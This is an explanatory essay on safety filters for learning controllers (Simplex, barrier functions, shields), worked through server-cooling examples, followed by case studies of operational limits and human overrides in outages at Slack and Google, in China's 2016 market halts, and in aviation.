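Engineers can check a controller before it runs if they can write down its logic, but a learning controller gets its behaviour from data, often through a neural network, and nobody can work out in advance what it will do in every situation. Engineers can instead let it optimise freely and pass each action it proposes through a safety filter, a simpler component that they can verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this run-time assurance. Google's regulation layer for network changes divides the work similarly.

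The filter reads the state of the system and the proposed action, then sends an action to the equipment. It has to keep the system safe while changing the proposed action as little as possible. Because the filter does not depend on how the controller works, engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats filters as a complement to testing and proof, which cannot cover every situation a system will meet.

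### States from which recovery is possible

A system can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to keep the system in a safe set, which contains only states from which the available actions can hold it within its limits indefinitely.

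For a car d metres from the wall, with brakes that slow it by b metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is √(2bd). With b = 5, this is 20 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres and 10 metres per second at 10 metres. On a wet road that reduces b to 1.25, the safe speed at 40 metres falls to 10 metres per second. A filter that still assumes a dry road would let the car go at twice the safe speed.

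### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running.

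Suppose a learning controller adjusts the cooling of a server room every five minutes, and the room must never exceed 27 degrees. The backup controller runs the cooling at full power, but the room can warm by one more degree before this takes effect. At each step, Simplex works as follows:

1. The learning controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the temperature that the action would produce.
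3. It simulates full cooling from that temperature and finds the peak.
4. If the peak is at most 27 degrees, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over.

If the room is at 25 degrees and the action would warm it to 25.8, the peak under full cooling would be 26.8, so the monitor allows the action. If the next action would warm the room by another 0.8 degrees, to 26.6, the peak would be 27.6, so the monitor rejects that action and starts the backup at 25.8. The previous check showed that recovery from there is possible.

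Engineers can also calculate the safe set in advance, which leaves the monitor with less to compute. For complicated systems this calculation may be intractable, or may give a set much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over too early. Simulating the recovery at each step avoids this calculation, but the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address overly small safe sets for path-tracking robots. They report that their version of Simplex kept the system safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

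A backup controller does not always need its own safety proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each new recovery plan as it runs. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

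Engineers also have to decide when the learning controller gets control back. If it resumes as soon as the room is safe again, it may push the temperature straight back up, making the cooling switch repeatedly between two settings. This chatter can wear out equipment. A monitor can prevent it by waiting until the room has cooled to, say, 24 degrees. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional design the backup keeps control for good. Their version returns control to the neural network and can retrain it to be safer.

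### Control barrier functions: changing the action as little as possible

Simplex replaces an unsafe action completely, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function searches for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The barrier function, h, measures the safety margin and is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.

For the server room, let x be the temperature and h = 27 − x. Assume for now that cooling takes effect at once, so that the controller can choose the change in temperature, u, at each step. The filter requires

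h(next) ≥ (1 − a)·h,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that engineers choose. Since h(next) = 27 − x − u, this is the same as

u ≤ a·(27 − x).

At 25 degrees, h is 2. With a = 0.25, the next value of h must be at least 1.5, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.5 degrees. The filter passes a proposed rise of 0.3 degrees unchanged but reduces a proposed rise of 0.8 degrees to 0.5.

Even if the controller always takes the largest permitted rise, the room goes from 25 to 25.5, 25.88 and 26.16 degrees, and approaches 27 without reaching it. After k steps, h is at least (1 − a)ᵏ times its starting value, so it cannot become negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives this proof of the general rule.

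The choice of a determines how early the filter intervenes.

| a | Largest rise at 25 degrees | Largest rise at 26 degrees | Largest rise at 26.8 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

When a = 1, the filter only prevents the next step from crossing the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this setting as permissive and values near zero as intervening early. A small value of a makes the room approach its limit gradually, but it also slows changes that would have been safe.

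Hobbs and colleagues compared Simplex and barrier filters in a simulation. A vehicle started 1.75 units from an obstacle, its main controller commanded full acceleration throughout, and the filter acted ten times a second. The Simplex filters switched from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filters reduced acceleration gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which smooth interventions generally confine a system to a smaller safe set than hard overrides do.

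Finding a valid h is the difficult part. If the cooling is slow, as in the Simplex example, 27 − x doesn't work because a room at 26.9 degrees could reach 27.9 even under full cooling. Engineers would have to define h as the gap between 27 degrees and the peak temperature the room would reach under full cooling. When the room is at 25 degrees, h is only 1, so with a = 0.25 an action could raise the peak by at most 0.25 degrees. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the same difficulty in robots, whose motors often directly change acceleration but not position.

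The filter also has to find the closest permitted action before the next step. For many systems in continuous time, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The problem is generally harder when time is divided into separate steps, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), and a solver may return an answer that is not the best one. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that the calculation for several barriers at once can be too slow for real-time use.

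The usual safety filter makes the smallest correction it can at each step, but this may not minimise the total correction over time. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) argues that such a filter ignores how the current action affects the corrections it will need later. A slightly larger correction now might avoid several later ones.

### A sensor error of 0.4 degrees

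The barrier rule uses the true temperature, but the filter has only a sensor reading. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.4 degrees, a reading of 25 could mean the room is at 25.4, so the filter should use a margin of 1.6 degrees instead of 2. With a = 0.25, the largest permitted rise then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 degrees.

A filter that doesn't account for sensor error can let the temperature exceed the limit even though every recorded reading is within it. If the sensor always reads 0.4 degrees too low and the controller takes the largest permitted rise at every step, the reading after six steps is 26.64 degrees but the true temperature is 27.04.

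Allowing for the error prevents this but reduces the usable range. If the sensor is accurate, the filter keeps the room below 26.6 degrees, and the company pays for 0.4 degrees of unnecessary cooling. A better sensor would therefore save energy without any change to the learning controller.

### Shields: blocking actions that break a formal rule

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. For example, a cooling pump might have to stay off for at least three steps after each stop, to protect its motor. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "next" and "until". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter from such rules and call it a shield.

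Shielding models safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The environment makes the worst move it can, and the controller loses if the system ever breaks a rule. A computer works out in advance the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states.

Suppose the room warms by at most one degree per step while the pump is off and does not warm while it is on. The limit is again 27 degrees. Working backwards from the end of the three steps gives the highest safe temperature at each point.

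| Steps for which the pump must still stay off | Highest safe temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 24 |

The shield therefore permits the controller to stop the pump at 24 degrees but not at 25. Stopping it at 25 would break no rule for two steps, but on the third step the room could reach 28 degrees while the pump still had to stay off. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow that stop.

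Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use the shield. It can give the learning program a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it only if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield also works during training, when a program that learns by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions. Designers can instead reduce the program's reward when it behaves unsafely, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not guarantee safety in operation and that the right penalty is hard to choose.

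Computing the shield requires only a rough model of the environment. The pump's model includes the temperature and a timer, but not the price of electricity or the workings of the neural network. However, the model must cover everything the real environment can do. If the room can warm by 1.2 degrees per step, it can reach 27.6 degrees after the pump stops at 24.

### When the guarantees fail

All three designs depend on a correct model, fresh data, a safe action that is always available, and enough power in the actuators, the parts that act on the system, such as brakes or chillers. If any of these is missing, the proof applies only to the model, not to the real system.

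The barrier rule tolerates some errors in the model. If every action warms the room twice as much as the model predicts, a = 0.25 in effect becomes 0.5, and the temperature still stays below 27 degrees. A constant error is worse because it can push the temperature past the limit. Suppose a blocked vent adds 0.3 degrees at every step and the model doesn't include it. Starting from 25 degrees, a controller that always takes the largest permitted rise passes 27 degrees on the fourth step, and the room eventually settles at 28.2 degrees.

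Engineers can protect against this by subtracting the worst disturbance they consider possible, here 0.3 degrees per step, from every permitted rise. At 25 degrees the controller may then add 0.2 degrees instead of 0.5. If the vent is clear, the filter holds the room below 25.8 degrees, which reduces the usable range by 1.2 degrees. The protection would still fail if a disturbance were larger than the engineers assumed.

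If the actuators are too weak, the filter can be left with no permitted action. Suppose the servers heat the room by 0.6 degrees per step and full cooling removes only 0.4, so the temperature rises by at least 0.2 whatever the controller does. Above 26.2 degrees, the barrier rule with a = 0.25 permits only a rise of less than 0.2, so no action satisfies it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. In this room, the backup would have to switch off servers because the cooling is already at full power.

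Some systems have no simple safe action. An ordinary aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air the way a car can stop on a road, so its backup might fly in a circle known to be clear. Hobbs and colleagues also mention safe orbits for spacecraft. A system may also stay safe but fail to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters check for dangers such as collisions, but not whether a vehicle can still pass its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

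### What old data does to a guarantee

Delay can make a barrier filter fail in the same way that it made the server controller overshoot in the earlier feedback example. Suppose the room has been steady at 25 degrees, every reading is one step old, and the controller always takes the largest permitted rise. With a = 0.25, the temperature stays below 27. With a = 0.5, it goes to 26, 27 and 27.5 degrees, because the filter calculates each rise from a margin that the previous step has already reduced. With fresh readings, both settings would be safe.

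In a computing cluster, the old data may be a record that shows free capacity. Bond and Khilji (2026), in *Budgeted Admission from Timestamped Capacity Records in Shared Clusters*, study a gate that decides whether to submit a job on the basis of such a record. In their model the capacity is either free or taken, and at each step it changes state with probability p. The probability that a record is wrong after D steps is

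q = (1 − (1 − 2p)ᴰ) / 2.

The gate also has a budget, which limits the probability that it submits a job when the capacity is taken. With p = 10% and a budget of 5 such submissions per 100 decisions, the formulas give the following results.

| Age of the record | Chance that it is wrong | Share of jobs submitted when the record shows free capacity | Successful submissions per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
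| 0 steps | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| 1 step | 10% | 100% | 45 |
| 3 steps | 24% | 41% | 15 |
| 6 steps | 37% | 27% | 9 |

When the gate uses a record three steps old instead of one step old, successful submissions fall by two-thirds under the same risk budget. Delivering the record faster would recover the lost submissions, but a gate that ignored the record's age would exceed the budget.

The gate must also estimate p from past data. An ordinary estimate is too low about half the time, and the gate then submits too many jobs. Bond and Khilji calculated the effect for 128 combinations of settings. With 2,000 past observations, a gate using the ordinary estimate had up to a 49% chance of exceeding its budget. When they used a cautious upper estimate instead, the chance stayed below 1% in every combination. In the median case, the cautious gate made 99% as many successful submissions as a gate given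 the exact value of p. In the worst tenth of cases, it made 83% as many or fewer.

These figures come from exact calculations on the model, so they contain no sampling error, but they depend on the model being right. For example, the model assumes that submitting a job does not change the capacity, whereas a real job uses some of it.

Bond and Khilji add a guard that does not need the probabilities. It sets a cumulative limit on failures and counts every submission as a failure until its result arrives. With a budget of 5%, the gate may have three failures after 60 decisions. If one job has failed and two results are still missing, the guard blocks the next submission. They prove that the total never exceeds the budget if the reported results are true. However, when results are late, the guard also blocks jobs that would have succeeded.

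The guard has had little practical testing. Bond and Khilji ran it in a small Kubernetes cluster for 32 decisions, in sequences of four with a budget of 10%. A 10% budget doesn't allow even one failure in four decisions, so the guard blocked everything and never had to handle a submitted job.

### Several filtered controllers on one resource

A barrier filter that is safe on its own may not be safe when several controllers share a resource. Suppose several controllers are using 800 kilowatts from a power supply with a limit of 1,000. Each has its own filter with a = 0.25, which lets it add a quarter of the remaining 200 kilowatts, or 50. One controller acting alone would raise the total to 850, but five acting at the same moment would raise it to 1,050, which exceeds the limit even though every filter applied its rule correctly.

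If each of n controllers can use up a fraction a of the safety margin h in one step, the margin left in the worst case is (1 − n·a)·h, which is negative once n is greater than 1/a. Engineers can divide the permitted rise of 50 kilowatts into fixed shares of 10 kilowatts for each of the five controllers, but any share belonging to an idle controller then goes unused. They can also send all requests through one filter that checks the combined total. CAPA does this for spare bandwidth by handling drain requests one at a time.

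Filters for different dangers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One architecture deals with the most critical danger first, so it may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. A single filter that accounts for both dangers may find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is harder to build and verify.

### Google's cooling controller

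In August 2018 Google announced that it had given a learning controller direct control of the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators found took too much effort to carry out (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the one that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The controller ran in the cloud, and each action then had to pass further checks:

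- The software discarded actions if it had low confidence in its prediction.
- It compared the chosen action with constraints that the operators had set.
- The local control system at the data centre checked the action again, against its own constraints.
- If the controller violated a constraint, the system moved smoothly to a neutral state.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules for running the cooling.

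This resembles Simplex, with the ordinary rules as the backup. The local check contributes most to independence, because it could block a bad action that the cloud software had approved. Gamble and Gao do not prove mathematically that the room would always stay within its limits.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings in return. Within this range, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao attributed the increase to additional training data and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

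The recommendations had saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures come from different systems and periods, so the difference between them does not measure how much saving was lost by narrowing the range. The published account is good evidence that a restricted controller can save energy, but weaker evidence about how often the restrictions were needed, because it gives no count of blocked actions, violations or returns to the ordinary rules.

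Google and DeepMind later tested learning controllers outside Google's own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two facilities, and listed staying within constraints among the main difficulties.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation provides direct evidence that a filter can prevent an accident. Since 2014, some F-16 fighter jets have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of Simplex whose main controller is the pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

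In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor called three times for him to recover, and that Auto GCAS took over at about the third call. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

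The designers also measured how long the system should wait before acting to avoid interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers judged that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A larger safety margin would have protected against more errors but also interrupted intentional low flying.

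A separate monitor checks the data Auto GCAS uses, because a false attitude reading could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, even if its calculations were correct. If a supporting system fails, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery. The pilot then has no automatic protection, which the designers judged safer than a manoeuvre based on false data.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for using run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex pattern of an unverified complex function, a monitor and one or more recovery functions. A 2021 revision refers to aircraft systems in general and allows for other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues see the standard as a near-term way to certify controllers that engineers cannot verify by traditional methods.

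Certification is demanding because commercial aircraft are allowed only about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The monitor, the switch and the data they use therefore need their own rigorous checks. A filter also adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for attackers to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

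## When does a limit make a failure worse, and who should be able to lift it?

A limit can do harm even when it works as its designers intended. Engineers usually set limits from experience of ordinary days, but an emergency may call for larger and faster action. Suppose the imagined company's limit of 120 servers an hour applied to switching servers on as well as off. If demand suddenly doubled at night, when 400 servers are running, the scheduler would need three hours and twenty minutes to start another 400, even though they were all in working order.

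Real emergencies have called for drastic action too. Disconnecting 1,500 MW might have prevented the blackout of August 2003, yet a rule against disconnecting more than 200 MW at a time would have seemed prudent the day before. The people who set a limit know less about an emergency than the people handling it. They also get little warning that the limit is too tight, because on ordinary days it never blocks anything.

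### China's market halts of January 2016

On 1 January 2016 China introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. If the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous day's close, all trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The index triggered both halts twice in the first four trading days.

| Date | Index down 5% | Trading resumes | Index down 7%, market closes |
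|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

After the first day, the regulator defended the halts as a cooling-off period that had protected investors (Science and Technology Daily, *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016). Two days later it suspended them. Its spokesman said the halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). He also blamed a "magnet effect", in which some investors traded early as the index neared the threshold and so pushed it there faster (Kankan News, 2016).

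The effect follows from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a fund has to sell 300 million yuan of shares by the close and would normally sell 100 million in each of the last three hours. If it expects the market to shut early, it sells all 300 million immediately. When many funds do this, their combined selling triggers the early closure.

Trading on 4 January fits that account. The index was down about 4% for most of the morning, and after the first halt its loss grew from 5% to 7% in six minutes. A UBS Securities analyst quoted by cnyes (2016) calculated that those six minutes accounted for about 11% of the day's trading in the index's shares, roughly two and a half times the average pace. But orders also pile up during any pause, and the market was already under pressure from weak economic data and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

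Jian, Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They studied futures on Chinese share indexes minute by minute and looked for price jumps, sudden moves too large for the market's usual volatility to explain. For CSI 300 futures, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the halts existed (0.48%) and 10 in 624 minutes afterwards (1.60%). Each percentage point the index moved closer to the first threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points. In a comparison period without halts, a large fall in the index had no such effect.

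On other measures Jian and colleagues found no magnet. Even close to the threshold, the price was about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility stayed level. The result for jumps depends on ten events, and it was not statistically significant for one of the three futures contracts. The researchers also left out all trading after the first halt each day, so they did not test the two rushes from 5% to 7%. (The corresponding author works at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute.)

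Other economists report stronger effects. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises steeply as a market nears a halt, and found support for it in trading data. Halts in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concluded that the January halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

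Some traders therefore probably rushed to sell, but nobody has shown how much of the fall they caused. The narrow gap between the thresholds is easier to criticise. Once trading resumed at 5% down, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to do it at once. American markets leave six points between their first two halts, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes.

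In these halts, the safeguard worked as written, and people changed their behaviour because they anticipated it. No optimiser, wrong input or mistaken command caused the halts. Software that plans ahead could respond to a known cap in a similar way, for instance by using up its daily allowance early.

### Slack's outage of 4 January 2021

Slack, a workplace messaging service, failed on the first working day of 2021. Its traffic rose overnight from the lowest of the year to some of the highest. A network hub that Amazon runs for Slack became overloaded and lost data, and Slack's web servers then spent much of their time waiting for replies from other systems.

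Slack's autoscaler added and removed servers based on how busy the processors were and how many worker threads, the slots in which a server handles requests, were in use. During the outage, requests spent longer waiting, which takes almost no processor time, so processor use fell and the autoscaler removed servers. Slack's engineers were investigating the outage on some of those servers and lost their connections. They stopped the autoscaler from removing servers. Meanwhile, the waiting requests occupied threads for longer, so the number of threads in use rose, and between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Pacific time the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers.

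A separate provisioning service had to set up each new server before it could take traffic. In its root cause report, Slack (2021) explained that this service could not keep pace and then ran into two limits. The half-finished servers used up a third limit.

| Limit | Effect on the recovery | How engineers removed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files the provisioning service could hold open | The service used one for each server it was setting up, and ran out | They raised the limit at 8:13 |
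| Amazon's rate limit on requests from customers | Setting up servers took longer | Amazon lifted it after Slack asked |
| Maximum size of the web fleet | Broken servers counted towards it and left no room for working ones | They deleted broken servers |

Most customers could use Slack again by 9:15, and errors returned to normal at 10:40, once Amazon had enlarged the network hub. The limits lengthened the outage. The cap on fleet size was several times the number of servers that Slack needs at its busiest, and would have been more than enough if it had counted only working servers.

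Yet the autoscaler also lacked a limit that would have helped, one on how many servers it requested at once. Suppose a provisioning service can finish 20 servers a minute and abandons any server that is not ready after 30 minutes, as Slack's did. If it works on 1,200 servers at once and splits its capacity evenly among them, they all need an hour, so it abandons every one. If it works in batches of 200, the first batch is ready in ten minutes and the last within the hour. Slack promised to test the provisioning service under heavier load and to review how fast the autoscaler may add servers, while Amazon raised its rate limit.

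This was ordinary automation acting on a misleading signal. The processor reading was correct, but it no longer showed how much work the servers had.

### Google's VPN gateways in June 2019

A protective state can also outlast the danger. Google's VPN gateways connect customers' private networks to its cloud. When the outage of 2 June 2019 disrupted Google's network, the software controlling the gateways in three regions entered a fail-safe state, which protects existing gateways from changes that might be wrong.

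The gateways in a fourth region, where Google Cloud reported no such problem, recovered at 3:40 p.m. Pacific time. Those in the three regions recovered at 4:30, after what the company called "additional intervention" to take the software out of its fail-safe state. That was 20 minutes after full service resumed on the network as a whole. Google did not publish how much of the delay the fail-safe state caused, or whether it had blocked any harmful changes, so its net effect is unknown.

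Software can enter such a state as soon as something looks wrong, but leaving it safely is harder because someone must first confirm that the new data are right. Freezing also protects existing customers better than new ones. In the same outage, Google's Cloud Endpoints, which manages access to customers' programs, kept serving existing programs with their old settings. Requests to programs created during the disruption failed unless the customer had turned on an option, off by default, that lets requests through when the control service is unreachable.

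### Separate limits for adding and removing

Engineers can avoid some of this harm by setting different limits for opposite actions. During the outage, Slack's staff stopped the autoscaler from removing servers but let it keep adding them. The default settings of Kubernetes and the imagined company's limit on switch-offs also restrict removing capacity more than adding it.

With two signals, the same principle means adding servers if either signal indicates that more are needed, and removing them only if both indicate that fewer are needed. This rule might have prevented the removals at Slack.

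Whenever a reading is falsely high, the company would pay for servers it does not need. Adding servers can also overwhelm the systems that support them, so additions still need a cap. Engineers can base the cap on how fast those systems have worked in tests.

Some systems have no protective action that is sure to be safe. For example, disconnecting customers in Spain could push up a voltage that was already too high, and a trading halt stops buyers as well as sellers.

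### Limits that change in an emergency

A limit can also depend on the state of the system. Slack's load balancers normally send requests only to servers that pass their health checks. When many servers fail the checks, the load balancers enter "panic mode" and spread requests over all servers. During one outage, network problems made healthy servers fail their checks. Slack credited panic mode, along with retries, with helping to restore service.

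Suppose 100 servers run at 60% load and 60 of them fail their checks. If the load balancer sends requests only to the other 40, they have to run at 150% and will probably collapse. In panic mode, the load balancer ignores the checks and every server stays at 60%. If only 10 of the 60 are really broken, about one request in ten fails and the user's program can try again. If all 60 are broken, six requests in ten fail.

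Some emergency rules loosen a limit, while others tighten it. A power line may carry more than its normal load for 15 minutes after a failure, whereas Kubernetes evicts programs more slowly when most of the servers in a zone appear to have failed. Engineers have to judge whether a wrong action or no action would do more harm. The grid operator knows that a line has failed and must keep power flowing, but Kubernetes may only have lost contact with healthy servers.

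Such rules are harder to test than a fixed cap because engineers have to test each state and the switch between them. The rules also need a reliable way to detect the emergency. China's halts also depended on the state of the market, and people could see exactly what would trigger them.

### Emergency access

Staff need a way to reach the controls when the normal route has failed. Google's backup plans for such a failure in 2019 included lowering the priority of less important network traffic to reduce congestion. But carrying out the plans added to the time engineers spent finding the cause. Google promised to update and test its emergency tools, and to include such failures in its regular disaster exercises.

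Slack lost its dashboards because they reached their database through the failing network. It planned to move the dashboards and database together, and it wrote instructions for reading the underlying data without the dashboards. Facebook's owner, Meta, had more trouble in October 2021. The VOID's podcast episode *Laura Nolan and Control Pain* recounts how staff accidentally took Meta's whole backbone network out of service, which also disabled the badge system that let employees into its buildings.

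A separate route costs money to build, and staff have to practise using it. Because it bypasses every limit, it is also attractive to intruders and to engineers in a hurry. Suppliers control some limits. Slack could raise its own file limit in minutes, but it needed Amazon's help with the other limit. Companies that depend on a supplier should therefore agree in advance how to reach someone who can lift the supplier's limits.

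### Can people use an override in time?

An override, a person's power to stop the automation or lift a limit, helps only if that person understands what is happening. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the hardest ones to the operator. The operator gets little practice running the system by hand because the automation normally runs it. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. When it does fail, the operator has to work out what has happened and then use a skill they have rarely practised, under pressure. Operators may therefore need more training when the automation seldom needs their help.

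In The VOID's episode, Laura Nolan, who wrote Slack's public account of its outage, applies Bainbridge's argument to data centres. Operators who once had to understand only the system now also have to understand the software that runs it. She calls automation a bad "team player" because it can be "very hard to direct" and people often can't find out what it has just done or will do next. She points out that no person who knew about the network trouble would have removed Slack's web servers, but staff had no simple way to tell the autoscaler about the emergency. Nolan wants a stop control that a person under stress can use without clicking through five screens. She also thinks it best to trust the human, because the human will always know more than the software.

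David Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a presentation from December 2025, brings a long-standing argument about such coordination up to date with evidence from aviation. Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, warns about software that takes the right action for its own model of the world when the real world is different. He draws on a new analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found several ways in which automation made it harder for crews to intervene:

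- Automated systems counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to recover.
- One system compensated for another's fault and hid it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state from which recovery was harder.
- Crews could not always tell which functions they controlled and which the automation controlled.
- The automation's errors made events move faster, and control passed to the crew late and abruptly.

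The same analysis found that crews were central to resolving these problems, usually by switching automated systems on or off. This supports giving people an override, though the analysis also shows that one can be hard to use. The Lion Air crew had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but they did not recognise the fault. Since the analysis covers only flights where something went wrong, it cannot show how often crews intervene successfully. Woods recommends displays that show what each automated system will do next, so that people can act before it does.

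*How your open loop control planes are causing outages*, a 2024 talk by Laura de Vesine, collects similar cases from data centres, in which a tool did something its user had not expected. One engineer meant to shut down a personal test cluster and instead reduced a production cluster to zero. Others tried to add servers in an emergency but removed some, because the tool asked for the new total and they miscalculated it or entered the number they wanted to add. Staff who request more servers may watch the load for some time before they realise that none have started.

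De Vesine recommends that tools show the effect of a command before running it, for example "This will remove 100 pods", and ask for confirmation only when the effect is unusually large. Otherwise people learn to click through the warnings. She selected her cases and gives no count of how often operators used the same tools correctly, so the cases are better evidence of how overrides go wrong than of how often they do.

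The time available depends partly on the limits. If a service has H spare servers and automation may remove at most r an hour, people have H/r hours before the service runs short. In the evening the imagined company has 400 spare servers. If its staff needed 76 minutes to find the cause and stop the software, as Google's engineers did in 2019, the limit could safely be as high as 315 an hour instead of 120.

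Finding the cause usually takes longer than lifting the limit. At about 8:05, some 50 minutes after the attempt to add 1,200 servers, Slack's engineers discovered that a system had hit its limit on open files. They fixed the problem eight minutes later. The 2025 cascade on the Spanish grid was too fast for any override.

### Who may lift a limit?

A company can let one operator lift a limit, require two people to agree, or forbid anyone to lift it during an incident. Outage reports seldom record who had this power, so comparisons of these options must rely mostly on reasoning from individual cases.

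| Rule | Failures it prevents | Failures it permits |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | Delay while a wrong limit blocks the repair | Slips, such as choosing the wrong cluster, and hurried decisions based on a wrong diagnosis |
| Two people | Slips that the second person can see | Mistakes that both people share, and delay when nobody answers |
| Nobody during an incident | Removal of a safeguard under pressure or by an intruder | An outage that lasts as long as the wrong limit |

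The first rule suits a case like Slack's file limit, where the cause was clear and raising the limit destroyed nothing. But it would also let an engineer who had confused two clusters remove the floor that protects the production cluster.

A second person helps most with that kind of slip. If an operator gives a wrong command once in 1,000 times, and a colleague independently misses one wrong command in ten, a wrong command gets through only once in 10,000 times. The benefit disappears if the colleague sees the same misleading screen or approves out of habit. A second approver would probably not have stopped Azure's engineers in 2012 from updating seven clusters at once, since they did so deliberately and believed the package was sound.

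Human approval also takes time, and a request for it can go unnoticed. In one of de Vesine's cases, automation paused a nearly complete software release and asked for approval in a chat channel. Nobody saw the message, and the release timed out while all the traffic was still going to a temporary group of servers. The next release began by shrinking that group to one server.

If nobody can lift a limit, the outcome depends on whether its designers foresaw the emergency. China's halts worked this way in practice, since each closure lasted for the rest of the day and the authorities suspended the rule only in the evening. Slack would have stayed down longer if its engineers had been unable to raise the file limit. But for a few limits, such as a floor below which a service cannot restart, it may be worth the risk to let nobody lift them, because lifting one by mistake would do more damage than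 waiting.

The three rules can be combined, since stopping automation is usually less dangerous than giving it more power. The imagined company could let any operator on duty stop the scheduler or raise the limit for switching on servers. Lowering the floor of 600 running servers could require approval from two people, who would both see the current load and how many servers the change would affect. If the second person does not answer within five minutes, the request should go to someone else instead of expiring.

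The company would also have to decide how an override ends. Staff who have just restored a service may forget to put a limit back, so the limit should return automatically after, say, an hour, with a warning beforehand. A stopped scheduler should stay off until a person restarts it, because Reddit's autoscaler caused damage in 2016 after another program switched it back on.

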